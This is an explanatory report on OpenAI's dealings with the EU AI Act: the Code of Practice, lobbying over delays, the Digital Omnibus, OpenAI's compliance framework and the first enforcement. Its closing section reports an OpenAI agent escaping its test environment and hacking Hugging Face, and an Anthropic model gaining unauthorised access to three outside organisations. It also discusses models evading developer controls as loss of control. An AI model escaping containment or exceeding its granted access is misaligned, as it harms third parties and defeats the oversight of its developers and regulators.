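### What model providers have to do

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four duties. The provider must document how it built the model and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting authors' and publishers' opt-outs from data mining. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

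Providers of models with systemic risk have the extra duties agreed in December 2023, including evaluating the model and protecting the hardware it runs on.

These provisions are short, and a company could read "evaluate" as a few days of prompting or as months of laboratory trials. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* describes its three chapters, which correspond to the Act's duties as follows:

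| Duty in the Act | Who has it | Where the detail is |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream companies | All providers | Transparency chapter |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Copyright chapter |
| Public summary of training data | All providers | A separate Commission template |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |

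The Transparency chapter is mostly a form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories use it to record the model's licence, technical specifications, uses and datasets, and keep this information up to date.

The Safety and Security chapter is far more demanding. A provider writes a framework setting out how it will measure risks and which levels of risk it will accept, then applies it to each model and reports the results to the AI Office. The provider must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

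### The missed deadline and the call to stop the clock

The Code was due by 2 May 2025. That day, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* that it would be late, perhaps by a couple of months. Officials were still aligning it with the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models and wanted the big AI companies to support it while the US government was pressing against it. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, leaving 23 days before the duties began instead of the three months that meeting the legal deadline would have left.

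In early July, a week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the rules for general-purpose AI models due in August 2025 and the high-risk rules due a year later. Within days, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period.

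The companies' complaint about time was fair. A provider that had waited for the Code could hardly rebuild its testing and paperwork in three weeks, and the Commission did not publish its guidelines or the template for the training-data summary until later in July.

But the duties had been public for a year, and the Act already contained something close to a grace period. *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems* (Satariano, 2025) noted that the new rules were "not enforceable until next year". The Commission could fine model providers only from August 2026, and models released before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. A two-year pause would have let companies release several more generations of models without any duty under the Act to test them.

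Bertuzzi's explanation also weakens the argument that the law should be suspended because the Code was late. If the delay was partly due to officials trying to win over the companies that would follow the Code, suspending the law would reward companies for being hard to please. Most of the letter's signatories did not make models and had no part in the delay. Mistral, a signatory that did make models, became the first leading AI company to commit to the Code about a week after the letter.

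The case for delay was stronger for high-risk systems. Their makers were counting on technical standards that Europe's standards bodies had not finished. Without those standards, a company that sells hiring software has to guess what counts as an adequate risk-management system and may have to redo the work once they are finished.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's own demands that year were vaguer. Its EU Economic Blueprint, published in April 2025, called on European policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs*. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* attributed the sentence to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and it is not Gianella's.

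OpenAI complained about the number of EU technology laws and regulators, which it put at about 100 and 270 respectively. According to The Decoder, the company supported the AI Act's central goal of making AI systems safe and attributed the problem to fragmentation, citing its difficulties with national data protection authorities, including Italy's, which had fined it in 2024. Heise's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* also reported that OpenAI supported the Act and hoped for a package to simplify the EU's digital rules.

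In its summary of the blueprint, OpenAI asks the EU to simplify its digital rulebook, harmonise rules and drop "redundant or obsolete proposals". The summary does not call for a delay or name any article of the Act that the company wanted to change, whereas the 2022 white paper went through the draft clause by clause. Most of the concrete proposals are about spending and skills: 300% more computing capacity by 2030, a €1 billion fund for pilot projects, and AI training for 100 million Europeans.

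The Decoder found many demands in the blueprint and few commitments from OpenAI. It also noted that the company favoured strict export controls in the United States while asking Europe to deregulate.

### OpenAI signs the Code

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign, provided that the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved "the current version". This condition protected OpenAI from committing to a text that governments might still change. In an update to its primer on the Act, dated the same day, OpenAI left out the condition and wrote of its "decision to sign" and to use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

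The AI Board and the Commission approved the Code just before the duties began on 2 August, and the Commission now lists OpenAI among the signatories. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) counted OpenAI as the second leading AI company to commit, after Mistral, which fits OpenAI's later claim that it was the first from the United States.

Other American companies were less willing. Google signed but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

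OpenAI's announcement was more accommodating than Google's. The company still wrote that "too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation" and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and small businesses, many of which are its customers. Much of the text promotes data centres, school programmes and start-up funds.

OpenAI presented the Code's safety requirements largely as confirmation of what it already did. It cited its Preparedness Framework, the policy it has used since 2023 to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and its system cards, which report test results for major models. If that was accurate, the safety chapter, the Code's longest, asked for little that was new to OpenAI. The announcement does not discuss the Copyright chapter, and it mentions training data only once, to say that OpenAI wanted the EU to assess how EU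 rules might affect the supply of such data.

### Gianella in Lillestrøm and Berlin

No remark by Gianella about the Code has been found in Politico Europe, Euractiv or MLex. He spoke publicly at length in June 2025, about five weeks before the Act's duties for AI models began, at a session on AI and the future of work in Lillestrøm, Norway. The live captions, published as the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Session 3 Sustainable digital growth* (2025), contain errors, but his argument is clear.

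In his prepared speech, he said everything else "starts with strong commitment to safety" and cited the Preparedness Framework and system cards, the same two examples OpenAI would use in July. Most of the speech was about access, skills and jobs. He said AI had so far automated tasks rather than whole jobs, and gave the example of radiology, where he expected better tools to help doctors see more patients without reducing the need for radiologists. Near the end, he said it was necessary to "get the balance right" between safety, access and innovation, and that no single company or government could do it alone. He did not say what he thought the right balance was, or whether the EU had achieved it.

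Gianella did not respond to other speakers' remarks about regulation and the AI Act during the panel discussion. Jennifer Bacchus of the US State Department said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and criticised European governments for policies aimed at American technology companies. Tomas Norvoll, a state secretary in Norway's industry ministry, said the EU was "doing a great job" with the Act but that there was still a very long way to go. Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the Commission, defended its approach as intervening only where necessary.

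The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt raised an issue closer to OpenAI's coming duties, saying that AI companies trained their models on people's work without asking, paying or even disclosing what they had used. The moderator turned next to Gianella, who replied that there was "a lot of joint learning we are still doing" about economic value and how people would use the tools. He then moved on to access and described a phone line OpenAI had set up so that people could reach ChatGPT from a landline.

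Gianella could have answered part of Gordon-Levitt's complaint by pointing out that the Act was about to require a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. But Gordon-Levitt wanted consent and payment, while the Act relies on rightsholders to opt out and has no provisions for paying them.

In his last contribution, Gianella spoke of curiosity and agency, and said that OpenAI's education staff were working on tools that push students to think before they get an answer. The session's topic partly explains his silence on the Act. Bitkom's *GPAI Code of Practice & Systemic Risk* (2025) lists him for a forty-minute panel about the Code in Berlin on 16 September, six weeks after the model duties began to apply. It also lists Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Evelyn Grass, who headed the AI division of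 Germany's economics ministry. No transcript or report of the discussion has been found, so it is unknown whether he took part as announced or what he said.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the kind of delay for high-risk systems that it had refused in July. Its Digital Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules would have started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules were delayed by sixteen months for the first group and by a year for the second.

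Providers of general-purpose models got no such postponement. OpenAI still benefited indirectly, because the delay gives its customers more time to meet the high-risk rules for products built on its models.

The company had welcomed the change while it was still a proposal. In the foreword to OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), published in January, Lehane praised the Commission for "welcome steps to ease compliance timelines for local players". Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI called simplification efforts like the Omnibus essential and proposed a one-year project to align the definitions and thresholds in the EU's digital laws. It argued that overlapping requirements take resources away from safety. This is the nearest OpenAI came in these documents to backing a delay. The Commission had already proposed the delay, and OpenAI endorsed it mainly on behalf of other companies.

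The second blueprint appeared around the time Gianella left the European policy post. OpenAI's statements from May to July 2026 came after he left that post, so they are evidence only of the company's position.

### OpenAI's account of its compliance

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the model duties. The statement described the Code as a shared framework for "transparency, safety, and security". It never used the word "copyright", although copyright is the subject of one of the Code's three chapters.

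Two weeks earlier, the companies that had signed the Code met the AI Office to discuss, among other things, web crawling and the notices rightsholders use to reserve their works, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

OpenAI's help page for customers partly fills the gap by linking to summaries of the training data for the company's models and providing a form for complaints under the Copyright chapter. The page does not explain how OpenAI decides which websites it may copy or what the company does when a publisher objects.

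The statement also covers less of the Transparency chapter than its headings suggest. Its passage on transparency is about marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Such marking belongs to a different code, on AI-generated content, which OpenAI had backed in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). The statement briefly mentions model documentation near the end, and the help page has instructions for customers who want to request it.

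OpenAI gave much more detail on safety and security. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had announced a document that serves as the public summary of the framework the Code requires. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code.

The framework sorts a model's abilities into tiers. For cyberattacks, a model in the first tier helps about as much as public sources do, or gives material help with known methods. A model in the second tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI tests which tier a model has reached, considers how well its safeguards work,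 and estimates the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, the company does not release the model until it has reduced it.

Two parts are weak compared with the Code. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four named risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on who runs them and how widely they spread. But people may already have been deceived by the time monitoring begins, and under the Code, providers should assess the risk before then.

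The other weak part is outside testing, which Gianella had recommended to investors in Stockholm. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators, while the Code generally calls for independent evaluation. The Code allows exceptions, for example when a model is about as safe as one already assessed.

OpenAI's description of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. The Act's definition, quoted by Verfassungsblog (2025), extends to foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, which need not involve deaths or a single incident. OpenAI's wording does not exclude such harm, but its two figures do not help measure it.

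### The first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. OpenAI still writes its own framework, but the Commission can now demand the evidence behind it, and OpenAI no longer has the final say on whether it is good enough.

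The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

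He had been asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. During the summer one had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the two incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Euronews article also reported that the office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

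Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market, which would help a company whose agent escaped during a test of an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

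OpenAI's own framework makes it harder for the company to argue that its internal tests don't concern the EU. The framework covers some models used only inside the company, where the danger is that they get around human oversight, and it counts evading a developer's controls as a form of loss of control.
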